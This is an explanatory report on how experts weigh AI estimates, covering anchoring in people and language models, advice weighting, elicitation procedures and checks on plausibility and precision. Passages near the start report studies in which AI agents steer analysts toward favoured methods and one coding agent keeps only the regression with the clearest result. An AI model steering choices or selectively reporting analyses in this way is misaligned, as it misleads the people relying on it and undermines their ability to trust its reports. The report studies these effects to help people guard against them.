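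The experiment used only one task, and the researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect measurable, so an ordinary assistant might have less influence. The results also do not show that analysts are better off without AI. Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked alone. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. But the analysts who worked alone had chosen to do so and were less experienced on average, which could explain some or all of the difference.

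### Changing a number by changing the method

An AI can change an estimate without giving a number. Suppose the transport official has the costs of five similar bridges: £30 million, £35 million, £40 million, £45 million and £100 million. The median is £40 million and the mean is £50 million. An AI assistant argues that the official should use the mean because expensive surprises happen and a budget should allow for them. The official agrees, calculates the mean and writes down £50 million. The assistant has raised the estimate by £10 million, but the weight on advice is undefined because the assistant gave no numerical advice.

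The farm task works the same way. One of its choices was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. If the programme raises the harvest per hectare by 6 per cent but farms spend 4 per cent more to do so, the harvest per unit of cost rises by only 1.9 per cent (1.06 / 1.04). The first figure is above the cooperative's threshold and the second is below it, although both are calculated correctly from accurate data.

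The choice of which farms to cover matters just as much. If half of the farms take part and each gains 6 per cent, the average gain is 6 per cent among participants and 3 per cent across the cooperative. An analyst can defend either figure, since the first measures the effect on farms that take the advice and the second measures the effect on the whole membership. Checking the calculation would not reveal the anchor's influence on this choice, because the calculation is correct. The analyst has to ask what the other reasonable method would have given.

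An AI agent can also pick a method because of the result it produces. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* gave its agents preferences, but in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) an agent chose an analysis this way without being told to prefer any result. The agent was using survey data to examine how attitudes to welfare related to the number of immigrants in a country. It ran the same regression on six attitudes and kept the one about government help for the unemployed, noting in its log that "it has the clearest negative estimate".

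The researchers then let the agent repeat its work on resampled versions of the data. They estimated that it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was statistically significant. An anti-immigration prompt made no apparent difference, since the agent chose the same analysis in 11 of 20 runs with that prompt. An expert who sees only the chosen regression, and not the five weaker results, will think the evidence is stronger than it is. Experts can avoid this by asking the agent for every analysis it ran, or by settling on the method before anyone sees a result.

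Sometimes the methods are not equally good, and the estimate measures the wrong thing. In one task from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a language model must predict which children will be reported to a child protection hotline again within six months, and staff want to use the prediction to decide which cases to investigate. But families they investigated in the past also received help, which may have prevented further reports.

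Suppose 60 per cent of high-risk children would be reported again without help and 20 per cent with it. If staff investigated every high-risk case and the families got help, the records would show only 20 per cent of these children reported again. If staff investigated no low-risk cases and 30 per cent of those children were reported again, a simple model based on these records would rank the low-risk children as in more danger. A social worker who gave the model's 20 per cent any weight would move away from 60 per cent, the risk without help, which is the figure that matters for the decision. The 20 per cent is accurate for the past cases, so testing it against similar records would not expose the problem. An experienced social worker might notice it by asking what happened to those families after the first call.

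### Why the studies disagree

| Professionals | Task | Quality of the advice | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security professionals | Three forecasts and a body weight | Mixed on the forecasts, nearly perfect on the weight | Gave it a weight below 0.3 |
| General practitioners | Cancer risk in written cases | Validated calculator | Gave it a weight of about 0.5 |
| Auditors | Correcting managers' estimates | Evidence labelled as coming from an AI or a specialist | Made smaller corrections with the AI |
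| Military cadets | Friendly or hostile aircraft | Right half the time | Followed wrong advice less often than the public |
| Judges in Virginia | Sentencing | Informative about reoffending, but not about blame | Gave longer sentences after high scores |
| Causal analysts | Choosing between methods | Both methods defensible | Chose the favoured method 86% of the time |

Part of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from the form of the answer. A doctor can move halfway towards a calculator's figure, but an analyst has to choose one method or the other. If two methods seem almost equally good, a slight preference can decide the choice, so a modest influence on what analysts believe can have a large effect on what they choose. The 86 per cent is therefore not equivalent to a weight on advice of 0.86.

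What the professionals could check also matters. Cadets could compare the AI's recommendation with the aircraft's wings and tail, and a wrong recommendation conflicted with what they saw. The analysts could check the agent's arguments too, but would have found them sound, because the researchers had picked methods that experts can defend. Expertise helps people reject bad arguments, but it protects them much less against a good argument for one side when nobody presents the other.

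The studies also differ in what the professionals received. The national security professionals saw a bare number after forming their own view, and most could easily stay close to that view. The analysts worked with their agent for about an hour and often chose a method during that time, so many had no firm position to defend. But analysts who had already stated a preference still reversed it in 60 per cent of disagreements, so the lack of a firm position does not fully explain the difference. The agent's reasons probably mattered, but none of these experiments gave the same professionals the same advice with and without reasons.

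"Expertise" meant something different in nearly every study. The cadets had military training and were good at the task itself. The national security professionals knew about world affairs, but there is no sign that they were good at judging a stranger's weight. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells had years of practice at the exact task, yet they still relied on the AI's estimate about as much as on their own earlier one. Familiarity with the technology is a separate kind of knowledge. In Logg's experiment, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from both people and algorithms. In the aircraft task, background in AI did not predict errors.

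The most skilled experts can lose the most accuracy by relying on a mediocre algorithm. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks possible tumours. The six most skilled readers missed significantly more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result is consistent with skilled readers giving too much weight to software less accurate than they were.

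An office choosing experts to work with an AI should therefore not select those whose estimates move least toward the AI's. It could test candidates on finished projects whose costs they don't know, showing them accurate AI estimates for some and poor ones for others, in random order. A candidate who gives the accurate estimates a weight of 0.7 and the poor ones 0.2 is using the AI well. One who gives both 0.2 is discounting the AI's estimates regardless of their quality, and would gain little from them.

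## Asking an AI for a number without supplying one

A language model's estimate can move towards a number in the question, much as a person's can. An expert who asks an AI "is 4,000 realistic?" may therefore get an answer influenced by their own guess and mistake it for an independent estimate.

### How the expert's guess comes back

Suppose an analyst thinks an earthquake has killed 4,000 people, and an AI would estimate 2,000 if nobody suggested a figure. The analyst asks whether 4,000 is realistic. The AI's estimate moves 30 per cent of the way towards 4,000, so its answer is 2,600. If the analyst gives that answer a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is

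0.5 × 4,000 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 4,000) = 3,300

It would have been 3,000 with the AI's unprompted estimate. The analyst meant to give the AI's view a weight of 0.5, but the unprompted estimate received only 0.35.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on how good the AI is compared with the analyst. If both have a typical error of 10 and their errors are independent, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.35 raises the typical error of the final estimate from 7.1 to 7.4, which hardly matters. If the analyst's typical error is 20 instead, the justified weight is 0.8, and cutting it by 30 per cent raises the typical error of the final estimate from 8.9 to 10.4.

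False agreement is probably the bigger problem. The analyst sees a gap of 1,400 deaths when the real disagreement is 2,000, and may report the figure too confidently. An office that judges the accuracy of its experts and its AI by the gaps between them would underestimate their typical errors by 30 per cent.

The analyst may also keep asking. If the next question is "what about 3,300?", the same AI answers 2,390, and averaging again gives 2,845. A third round gives about 2,550. The AI has no new evidence, but the analyst has now counted its estimate three times. The AI's estimate therefore gets too little weight in the first round, because the question contains a guess, and too much after repeated asking.

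The figures in this example are calculated, not observed. The experiments below measured how far a supplied number moves an AI's answer, but none had an expert give the AI a guess and then measured how the AI's answer affected the expert's estimate.

### Tests with suggested numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on 100 questions, chosen partly because the models were unlikely to know the answers. For 60 questions, the researchers first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then asked for the number itself. This is close to asking whether 4,000 is realistic. The other 40 questions followed an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers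 usually collected 100 answers to each version of a question.

The researchers counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low figures produced significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. Across both kinds of question, the share anchored ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B, a large model that reasons before answering, to 61 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model. On the comparison questions alone, the average index was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.32 for Qwen3-235B, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Slot-machine numbers had less effect on the larger models, anchoring GPT-4o on 13 per cent of questions, compared with 37 per cent for the comparison questions.

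The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. An AI that moved 30 per cent of the way on every question, like the one in the earthquake example, would score zero. The averages can overstate anchoring, because the researchers ignored minus signs and so counted answers that moved away from the figure as anchoring too. The results are good evidence that a suggested figure can move a model's answer a long way, but they give at best a rough idea of how far.

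Huang and colleagues also tried six remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of comparison questions that remained anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Adding background knowledge | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Giving it a second turn to improve its answer | 36.7% | 55.0% |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 38.3% | 43.3% |
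| Changing how the model selects words (the better of two settings) | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Having it set its own standard before answering | 19.0% | 34.5% |

With 60 questions, a change of 1.6 points is one question, so most of these differences mean little. Only the last remedy clearly helped, but it made both models worse on the slot-machine questions. Inviting the model to reconsider, as many people do when an answer looks odd, raised the share for Qwen2.5-7B by seven questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* also cites an experiment in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored after instructions to ignore the number, so it is easier to leave the number out than to cancel its effect afterwards.

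### Which models resist

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a number shifts a model's answer less because the model has learned the correct answer or because it assigns a high probability to one answer, right or wrong. They used six small open models from the Llama and Qwen families and 50 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, sometimes preceded by a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. They calculated each model's probability for every answer with and without the slot-machine number, and defined certainty as the highest probability the model gave any answer without that number.

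The anchor shifted about 4 percentage points less probability between the answers for each standard deviation increase in the model's certainty. After the researchers controlled for certainty, the model's accuracy had no detectable effect. The result held when they extended the test to 99 questions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) concludes that anchoring is not simply a lack of factual knowledge.

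An analyst should therefore not assume that a steady answer is correct. A model may estimate 2,000 deaths whatever figure the analyst suggests and still be wrong, while a model whose answer moves easily may have started close to the truth.

High numbers also had more influence than low ones. In the models trained to follow instructions, probability shifted towards a high number on 78 to 86 per cent of questions, but towards a low number on only 50 to 64 per cent, not much better than chance. An analyst who tests an AI only with a low figure could wrongly conclude that it resists suggestion. But the experiment used small models and fixed lists of answers, so newer systems that answer freely may behave differently.

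*Multi-Estimate Elicitation* tested newer systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 50 questions with known answers. Each high figure was 2.25 times the low one. When the prompt attributed the figure to a random number generator, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed on average. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, came close to copying the supposedly random figures. Its index was 0.95 on the logarithmic scale, which means that its answers after the high figure were about 2.15 times those after the low one.

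The small effects in the leading systems are limited evidence that these systems resist anchoring. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the true answers that the study dropped both from its main anchoring tests. A system that knows a mountain's height has no reason to use a suggested number. Such questions cannot show how the same system would respond when nobody knows the answer, such as the death toll on the day after an earthquake. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, addresses a related problem by separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, since a model may ignore a number from a slot machine but still be swayed by one from an analyst.

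### Asking for several estimates in one answer

The multi-estimate study mainly tested whether a model does better when it gives five estimates, each with a weight, and the researcher averages them. This method lowered the anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The ratio of the high group's answers to the low group's fell from 2.15 to 1.32 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 1.03 to 1.17 for gpt-oss-120b.

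The effect on accuracy was just as mixed. A later part of the study tested four other configurations on probability problems with a calculable answer. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points with a single estimate, 7.8 with five unweighted estimates and 10.5 with five weighted estimates. On a second kind of problem, which presented the same facts in positive or negative terms, five unweighted estimates cut the error from 7.9 points to 0.1. Asking the model to work through the arithmetic produced smaller errors than all of these methods on both kinds of problem.

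Five estimates in one answer are also not independent. The model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, so the first can anchor the rest. An analyst who wants to know how much an AI's answer varies has to ask the question again in a new conversation.

### How much depends on the design

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how easily a researcher could reach almost any conclusion about anchoring in language models. It combined nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the anchors, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for excluding outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of the same experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1, which is more anchoring than people usually show.

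Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. Some of the range is probably noise, because the index is unstable when the two anchors are close together. But the choice of model and question clearly matters in other work too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examined answer probabilities in six open models and found mostly positive effects that varied greatly in size between models.

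The analyst therefore cannot apply a published index to a question about an earthquake. The 30 per cent in the example is plausible, but the figure for a particular AI and question could be close to zero or more than twice as large. Finding it requires testing that AI on that question.

### AI referees and players' odds

Most of these experiments used trivia. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) examined a task closer to professional judgment. In a wargame, players propose actions and a referee decides how hard each one is. In the games Epstein studied, each player stated a probability of success, the referee set a target from 1 to 20, and a twenty-sided die decided the result. A rulebook turned stated odds of 60 per cent into a target of 9, and higher odds into lower targets. Epstein had AI systems referee 378 actions from nine games again, either by adjusting the rulebook's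 target or by setting their own.

| Who set the target | Correlation between the stated odds and the target |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook's target | −0.93 |
| Claude Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook's target | −0.60 to −0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | −0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | −0.14 to −0.41 |
| Four AI systems, using their median | +0.09 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the referee's target followed the player's odds exactly. The ranges for Opus 5 come from two ways of running it. Both models had the same instructions, but Gemini left the rulebook's target unchanged in 93 per cent of its rulings, while Opus did so in only 16 per cent.

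These correlations don't measure anchoring directly. Players presumably give higher odds to easier actions, and a good referee would also set lower targets for those actions. Epstein did not vary the odds at random, and the AI systems that set their own targets could still see the odds. The referees given a starting target were also following instructions when they stayed near it. Still, the comparison suggests that telling an AI to "start from my 4,000 and adjust it" will tie its answer to the analyst's guess more closely than mentioning the guess in passing would.

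The starting target also made the rulings more repeatable. When each AI refereed the same actions again with the same die rolls, 2.9 per cent of outcomes changed for Opus and 6.1 per cent for Gemini if it had adjusted the rulebook's target, compared with 15.9 and 13.5 per cent if it had set its own. An analyst who always includes 4,000 in the question will likewise get more consistent answers, partly because that number pulls every answer towards it. With a pull of 30 per cent, unprompted answers of 1,000 and 3,000 become 1,900 and 3,300, so the gap shrinks from 2,000 to 1,400 without any new evidence.

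### A procedure for asking

The following steps combine findings from different experiments with some inference. None of the experiments tested the whole procedure.

The analyst should leave their own estimate out of the question, along with hints such as "surely it's in the thousands". They should ask "how many people did this earthquake kill?" and give the facts the AI needs to answer, including numbers such as the magnitude, the time of day and the local population. This step takes no extra work and has the best support, because in many of the experiments the answer moved when the researchers changed only the suggested figure.

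An existing estimate from someone else, such as a government's provisional count, is harder to classify. It may be the best evidence available, but if the analyst has already used it, an AI given the same estimate will not provide an independent check. The analyst can ask the AI once with the estimate and once without it, and keep the two answers separate. These points are inferences.

The analyst should start a fresh conversation, because the model still reads any number mentioned earlier in an existing one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) ran 192,000 evaluations in which an AI graded a piece of work. They found that an earlier score in the accompanying data pulled the new grade towards it, even though nobody had asked the AI to consider that score. For the same reason, the analyst should remove their estimate from any document they upload,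 including its title and comments, and switch off features that carry information over from earlier conversations. The evidence comes from grading, so applying it to casualty estimates is a modest inference.

*Repeated questions in several wordings.* Epstein's repeated rulings show why one answer is not enough when the AI sets its own number. Vaccaro's demonstration is a reason to vary the design too, though it does not establish how much each change of wording matters. The analyst might use three wordings and ask each four times, each time in a new conversation. These numbers are a judgment, not an experimental result. One wording could ask for the number of deaths, another for deaths per 10,000 residents, and a third could present the same facts in a different order. If the wordings produce medians of 1,900, 2,000 and 2,200, the overall median is a reasonable summary. If they produce 900,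 2,000 and 5,000, the estimate depends heavily on the wording, and asking the first one another fifty times will not help.

*Recording the spread.* The analyst should decide how to combine the twelve answers before seeing any, then write down all of them, including the odd ones. Otherwise it is tempting to keep asking until an answer near 4,000 appears. A narrow spread means that the AI's answer is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, because an error in the model's training data would affect all twelve. In Epstein's experiment, the spread of the four referees' views did not indicate which rulings were fragile. Owusu and Feldman's result suggests that an AI with a narrow spread will be harder to move, since repeated answers roughly indicate how strongly a model prefers one of them. However, they did not test this with freely written answers.

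*Insert a high and a low figure.* Once the analyst has the unprompted answers, they can measure how easily a suggestion moves them. If the median was 2,000, multiplying and dividing it by 1.5, as the multi-estimate study did with the true values, gives test figures of 3,000 and about 1,330. In new conversations, the analyst asks whether the toll was higher or lower than one of these and then asks for an estimate. Suppose the typical answer is 2,260 after the high figure and 1,770 after the low one. The logarithmic anchoring index is then

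ln(2,260 / 1,770) / ln(3,000 / 1,330) = 0.30

This test needs more than a handful of answers. If answers to the same question typically vary by about 20 per cent, ten answers per figure give a standard error of about 0.11, so the true index could plausibly lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Forty answers per figure would halve the standard error. Comparing each group with the unprompted answers also shows whether the high figure had more effect than the low one, as Owusu and Feldman found.

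The method comes directly from the experiments, but how to use the result is inference. An index near 1 suggests that the AI has almost no view of its own on the question, which is a reason to give its estimate less weight. An index near 0 means that a stray number in the conversation probably did little harm, but it does not show whether the estimate is right. The final estimate should not include the answers from this test, because the analyst chose the figures that influenced them.

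The index can also help an analyst who has already asked "is 4,000 realistic?" and received 2,600. If the AI moves 30 per cent of the way towards a suggested figure, its unprompted estimate would have been about (2,600 − 0.3 × 4,000) / 0.7, or 2,000. This correction is rough because the AI may move by a different percentage for 4,000 than for 3,000. The result also depends heavily on the index, since an index of 0.1 would give about 2,440 and an index of 0.5 would give 1,200. Asking again without the figure is therefore better whenever there is time.

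## Checking whether the number is plausible and how precisely it is stated

Suppose an engineer expects a bridge to cost £40 million. An AI estimate of £70 million is far from that, but it could be right. An estimate of £40 billion is impossible, and probably means that someone confused pounds with thousands of pounds. An estimate of £41,873,226.14 is close to the engineer's own and plausible, but nobody can predict the cost of a bridge to the penny. Distance from the expert's belief, impossibility and the number of digits affect anchoring differently, so it helps to check them separately.

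### Impossible numbers

An obviously false number can still move an estimate. In one of their 1997 experiments, Strack and Mussweiler asked 67 students eight questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Before estimating each answer, the students compared it with an anchor. For Gandhi, who died at 78, the plausible anchors were 64 and 79, and the implausible ones were 9 and 140.

Estimates were 0.42 standard deviations higher after high anchors than after low ones when the anchors were implausible, and 0.17 higher when they were plausible. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the implausible anchors clearly still influenced estimates. The students answered the comparison question about 10 per cent faster with implausible anchors than with plausible ones, which suggests they recognised these anchors as absurd.

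Most of the implausible anchors were also more than ten standard deviations from the typical guess, compared with about one for the plausible anchors. The anchoring index was therefore roughly 0.08 for the plausible anchors and 0.02 or less for the implausible ones. An absurd number moves an estimate only slightly relative to its distance, but it can still move the estimate noticeably because that distance is so large.

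Later studies disagree about how strongly extreme anchors affect judgments. Wegener and colleagues (2001) reported that extreme anchors can have less effect than moderate ones, whereas the metastudy with 1,968 participants found that they had more. Both could be right if an anchor's effect grows as it becomes more extreme, up to a point, and then weakens, but an office can't know in advance where that point is. If a faulty spreadsheet puts the cost of a bridge at £40 billion, it is safer to correct the figure before the engineer sees it than to rely on the engineer to disregard it.

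### Distant numbers

Distance is easier to measure in studies of advice because they record people's initial estimates. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them other students' estimates and let them revise their own. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although they earned a bonus for accuracy. In a sample question, a student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 sees an estimate of 1830. A weight of 0.27 gives 1885, while averaging the two gives 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct date, 1869.

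In two further studies, Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their initial estimate. But a smaller weight can still produce a larger shift. Someone who gives a weight of 0.5 to advice 10 units away moves their estimate by 5 units, while a weight of 0.2 on advice 100 units away moves it by 20. In the six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, the weight fell for distant advice, but the absolute shift kept growing.

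People in those experiments also gave little weight to advice that was very close to their initial estimate, often because they kept that estimate unchanged, but the advice still made them more confident. That confidence is justified if the adviser reached the number independently. If an engineer and an AI both relied on the same out-of-date price list, their agreement is weak evidence of what the bridge will cost.

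Giving less weight to advice that is far from one's own estimate can be rational. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010) show in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is* that this follows when people know their own competence better than the adviser's. A large gap between the two estimates is then evidence that the adviser is unreliable.

The gap between the engineer's estimate and the AI's can be strong evidence about whether the AI is working properly. Suppose the engineer's typical error is £10 million. The AI has the same typical error in 80 per cent of cases, but in the other 20 per cent something has gone wrong and its typical error is £100 million. All errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The engineer can then use the size of the gap to work out how likely it is that the AI is working properly, and how far to move towards the AI's estimate.

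| Gap (£ million) | Chance that the AI is working properly | Justified weight | Justified shift (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 76% | 0.38 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The engineer should adjust their estimate less when the AI's estimate is £100 million away than when it is £10 million away. People in the advice experiments kept adjusting more as the gap grew, which would be overreliance in this example. Whether it was overreliance in the experiments depends on how often the advice was badly wrong. The table also assumes that the engineer's own typical error is £10 million, and an overconfident engineer would start rejecting good estimates at too small a gap.

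### Errors that look plausible

In the same example, an AI error does the most damage when it creates a gap of about £30 million, which is large enough to matter but small enough to look like an ordinary disagreement. The engineer has no reason to reject the number, because an AI that was working correctly would often produce the same gap.

Greater skill helps an expert only slightly in detecting a faulty AI. Suppose the engineer's estimate and the AI's differ by £20 million. An engineer with a typical error of £10 million should think it 91 per cent likely that the AI is working properly, and one with a typical error of £5 million should think it 88 per cent likely. The better engineer should move only £3.5 million towards the AI's estimate, compared with £9.2 million for the other, almost entirely because a more accurate expert needs the AI less.

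The pathologists who estimated tumour cells faced errors of this kind, and the AI's poor estimates probably pulled their own estimates towards them. An expert who compares the AI's figure with their own expectation will catch the £40 billion estimate for a bridge, but to catch an estimate that is £20 million too low, they will usually need to look at how the AI arrived at it.

### Precise numbers

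A seller who asks €27,750 for a car tends to get higher counteroffers than one who asks €28,000. By March 2016, all 49 published studies on the question had found that a more precise number is a stronger anchor, but almost all of their participants were amateurs. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested 1,320 experts and amateurs in five experiments.

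In the first study, German estate agents and people from other occupations read a detailed listing for a house. The asking price had between two significant digits (€980,000) and eight (such as €978,781.63). All prices were within about 0.1 per cent of €980,000. Participants made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

Each extra digit raised the most the amateurs would pay by about €30,000. With the estate agents, who had 17 years' experience on average, extra digits helped the seller only up to a point. The curve fitted to the agents' responses rises from about €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at five, then falls to €616,000 at eight. A second experiment, in which jewellers and amateurs priced a diamond necklace, found a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

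The other three experiments used fewer levels of precision. For example, the seller of a used car asked for €28,000, €27,830 or €27,837.63, or a price slightly above €28,000 with the same number of digits. The table gives the average maximum that participants would pay.

| Participants and item | Round price | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
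| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64 million | €21.95 million | €19.85 million | Not tested |
| Car salespeople, used car | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Mechanics, used car | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Recruiters, starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

The plant's very precise price was €25,748,637, so the reversal doesn't depend on cents. Loschelder and colleagues attribute it to how experts judged the seller. Amateurs took extra digits as a sign that the seller knew the item's value, while experts took too many as a sign of incompetence. Participants' ratings of the seller fitted this explanation. A rival theory, that a precise number makes people adjust in smaller steps, predicts no reversal. The researchers tested it by counting the digits in people's counteroffers, a crude measure of adjustment, and found no support for it.

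Giving a reason for the precise digits restored most of the anchor's effect. The car's seller said they had adjusted an expert's appraisal for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. Salespeople who read this explanation were willing to pay about €2,400 more than those who saw the same very precise price without it. The recruiters responded similarly to a candidate who described a salary analysis, but the evidence there is weaker (*p* = 0.063). Some of the added effect was probably justified, because a price based on an appraisal is better evidence of a car's value than a price with no explanation.

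The mechanics had almost as many years in the motor trade as the salespeople, but sold few cars and responded like amateurs. This suggests that negotiating experience matters more than knowledge of the item. *How and why different forms of expertise moderate anchor precision* (Frech, Loschelder and Friese, 2019) tested this idea in a preregistered field experiment in which 400 estate agents negotiated over either a house or a motor yacht. Too much precision backfired in both cases, even though estate agents have no special knowledge of yacht prices.

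All these offers came from human sellers or job candidates, and the participants were deciding what to pay. Loschelder and colleagues think the reversal probably requires a person whose competence the expert can judge, and a market in which round numbers are normal. They suggest it may not occur in share dealing, where everyone expects exact prices. People also expect exact figures from a computer, so an engineer may see nothing odd in an AI estimate of £41,873,226.14. An engineer who rarely negotiates might respond as the mechanics did and give the figure more weight because it is so precise. If giving a reason restores the anchor's effect, a language model can supply a fluent one for almost any figure, whether or not it calculated that figure. These are inferences from experiments that did not use AI estimates.

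Most of the digits add no useful information. Rounding to the nearest £5 million adds an error with a variance of 5² / 12, or about 2. If the AI's typical error is £10 million, its error variance rises from 100 to 102 and its typical error to £10.1 million. An office can round the estimate before showing it and lose almost no accuracy. Rounding only slightly could strengthen anchoring among experienced negotiators, since the estate agents would pay about €2 million more for the plant when it was priced at €25,750,000 than at €25,748,637.

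### Points, ranges and distributions

An AI can present its estimate as a single point, a range or a full distribution. An expert given only a point cannot tell how much weight it deserves. Suppose the AI's estimate is £42 million and the engineer's typical error is £10 million. If the AI adds that there is an 80 per cent chance of a cost between £29 million and £55 million, its implied typical error is also about £10 million, and the justified weight is 0.5. If the range runs from £17 million to £67 million, the implied typical error is nearly £20 million and the justified weight is only 0.2. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It also requires the AI's 80 per cent ranges to contain the actual cost about 80 per cent of the time, which the office can check by counting how many past costs fell inside them.

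A full distribution also shows whether the risks are lopsided. Bridges run £20 million over their estimates more often than £20 million under, which a symmetrical range does not show. But a range or distribution contains several numbers that could act as anchors, and an official under pressure to save money may look only at the lowest.

The expert can answer in these forms too. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) asked 732 Americans about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in Rome on a particular night. Most first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor of $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others drew a distribution of the prices by dragging bars on a chart that ran from $0 to $799.

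Estimates of the average were $189 higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When people drew a distribution, the difference between the averages of their distributions was only $80. The distributions also changed in shape:

| Anchor | Average of the distribution | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $363 | $151 | 0.36 |
| $134 | $339 | $141 | 0.48 |
| $546 | $418 | $134 | 0.05 |

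Positive skewness means a long tail of high prices. The high anchor removed nearly all of the skewness, as people moved the bulk of their distribution up towards $546. The low anchor's effect on skewness was not statistically significant. Both anchors made the distributions narrower. If an AI's estimate narrows an engineer's distribution for a bridge's cost by as much, an office that sets its contingency fund at one standard deviation would put aside up to 11 per cent less, without having learned anything that justifies a smaller fund.

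The hotel result may not apply to bridges, because participants described how prices varied between hotels, which is different from being unsure about a single cost. The chart may also have reduced the anchoring effect by pulling answers towards its middle, near $400. But people who drew distributions were also more accurate about the average, by $32 after the low anchor and $37 after the high one, which gives the method some support.

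Drawing a distribution did not permanently remove the anchor's influence. When the same people then estimated the average directly, their answers still differed by about $145. An office that asks an engineer for a distribution should therefore calculate the average from it instead of asking for a separate figure afterwards. Holm and colleagues varied how people answered but not how the anchor was presented, so their results do not establish whether an AI should show a point, a range or a distribution.

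### Four checks

A few checks can catch errors that the size of the gap between the expert's and the AI's estimates does not reveal. These checks are an inference from the findings above, and none of the experiments tested them. Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge with a 9,000-square-metre deck will cost £48 million, and the AI's estimate is £40 million.

The engineer starts with the base rate, meaning what similar projects have cost. If past bridges cost between £4,000 and £7,000 per square metre of deck, this one should cost between £36 million and £63 million, and the AI's figure falls within that range.

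The engineer next checks the units and anything else that changes what the number measures: the currency, whether the figure is in thousands or millions, which year's prices it uses, and whether it includes tax, design fees and land. An estimate in prices from five years ago can easily look reasonable but be far too low. We assume here that the two estimates cover the same things in the same year's prices.

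The third check compares the AI's estimate with the lowest and highest costs the engineer would believe. If, for example, these are £38 million and £60 million, the AI's estimate of £40 million is within the range. An estimate outside the range may still be right, but it needs an explanation before the engineer gives it any weight.

Finally, the engineer checks the inputs. The AI's working uses a deck area of 7,200 square metres, taken from an earlier drawing. At the same cost per square metre, the correct area gives £50 million. With a weight of 0.5 on the AI's figure, the final estimate is £49 million instead of £44 million. If the AI gives no working, the engineer can ask it to list the quantities and prices it used, then multiply them out. A total that doesn't match the AI's estimate is a warning. A match is only mildly reassuring, because a list written afterwards may not show how the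 AI reached its number.

When a check fails, correcting the input and getting a new estimate is better than adjusting the faulty one by eye, because the students who rejected 140 as Gandhi's age still gave higher answers. A colleague who isn't making the estimate could do most of the checking, so that the engineer never sees the faulty figure.

The office should check AI estimates that agree with the engineer's as carefully as those that don't. If the engineer inspects the inputs only when the two estimates differ by more than £5 million, an AI estimate based on too small a deck area will go unchecked when the engineer's own estimate is too low by a similar amount. Nobody else is likely to notice the error in those cases either.

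## Recording the expert's estimate before showing the AI's

An office that wants estimates for a bridge from both an engineer and an AI can arrange the work in three ways. In AI-first work, the engineer sees the AI's estimate before giving one. In expert-first work, the engineer writes down an estimate, sees the AI's, and may then revise. In separate work, the engineer and the AI each produce an estimate without access to the other's, and the office combines the two with a formula.

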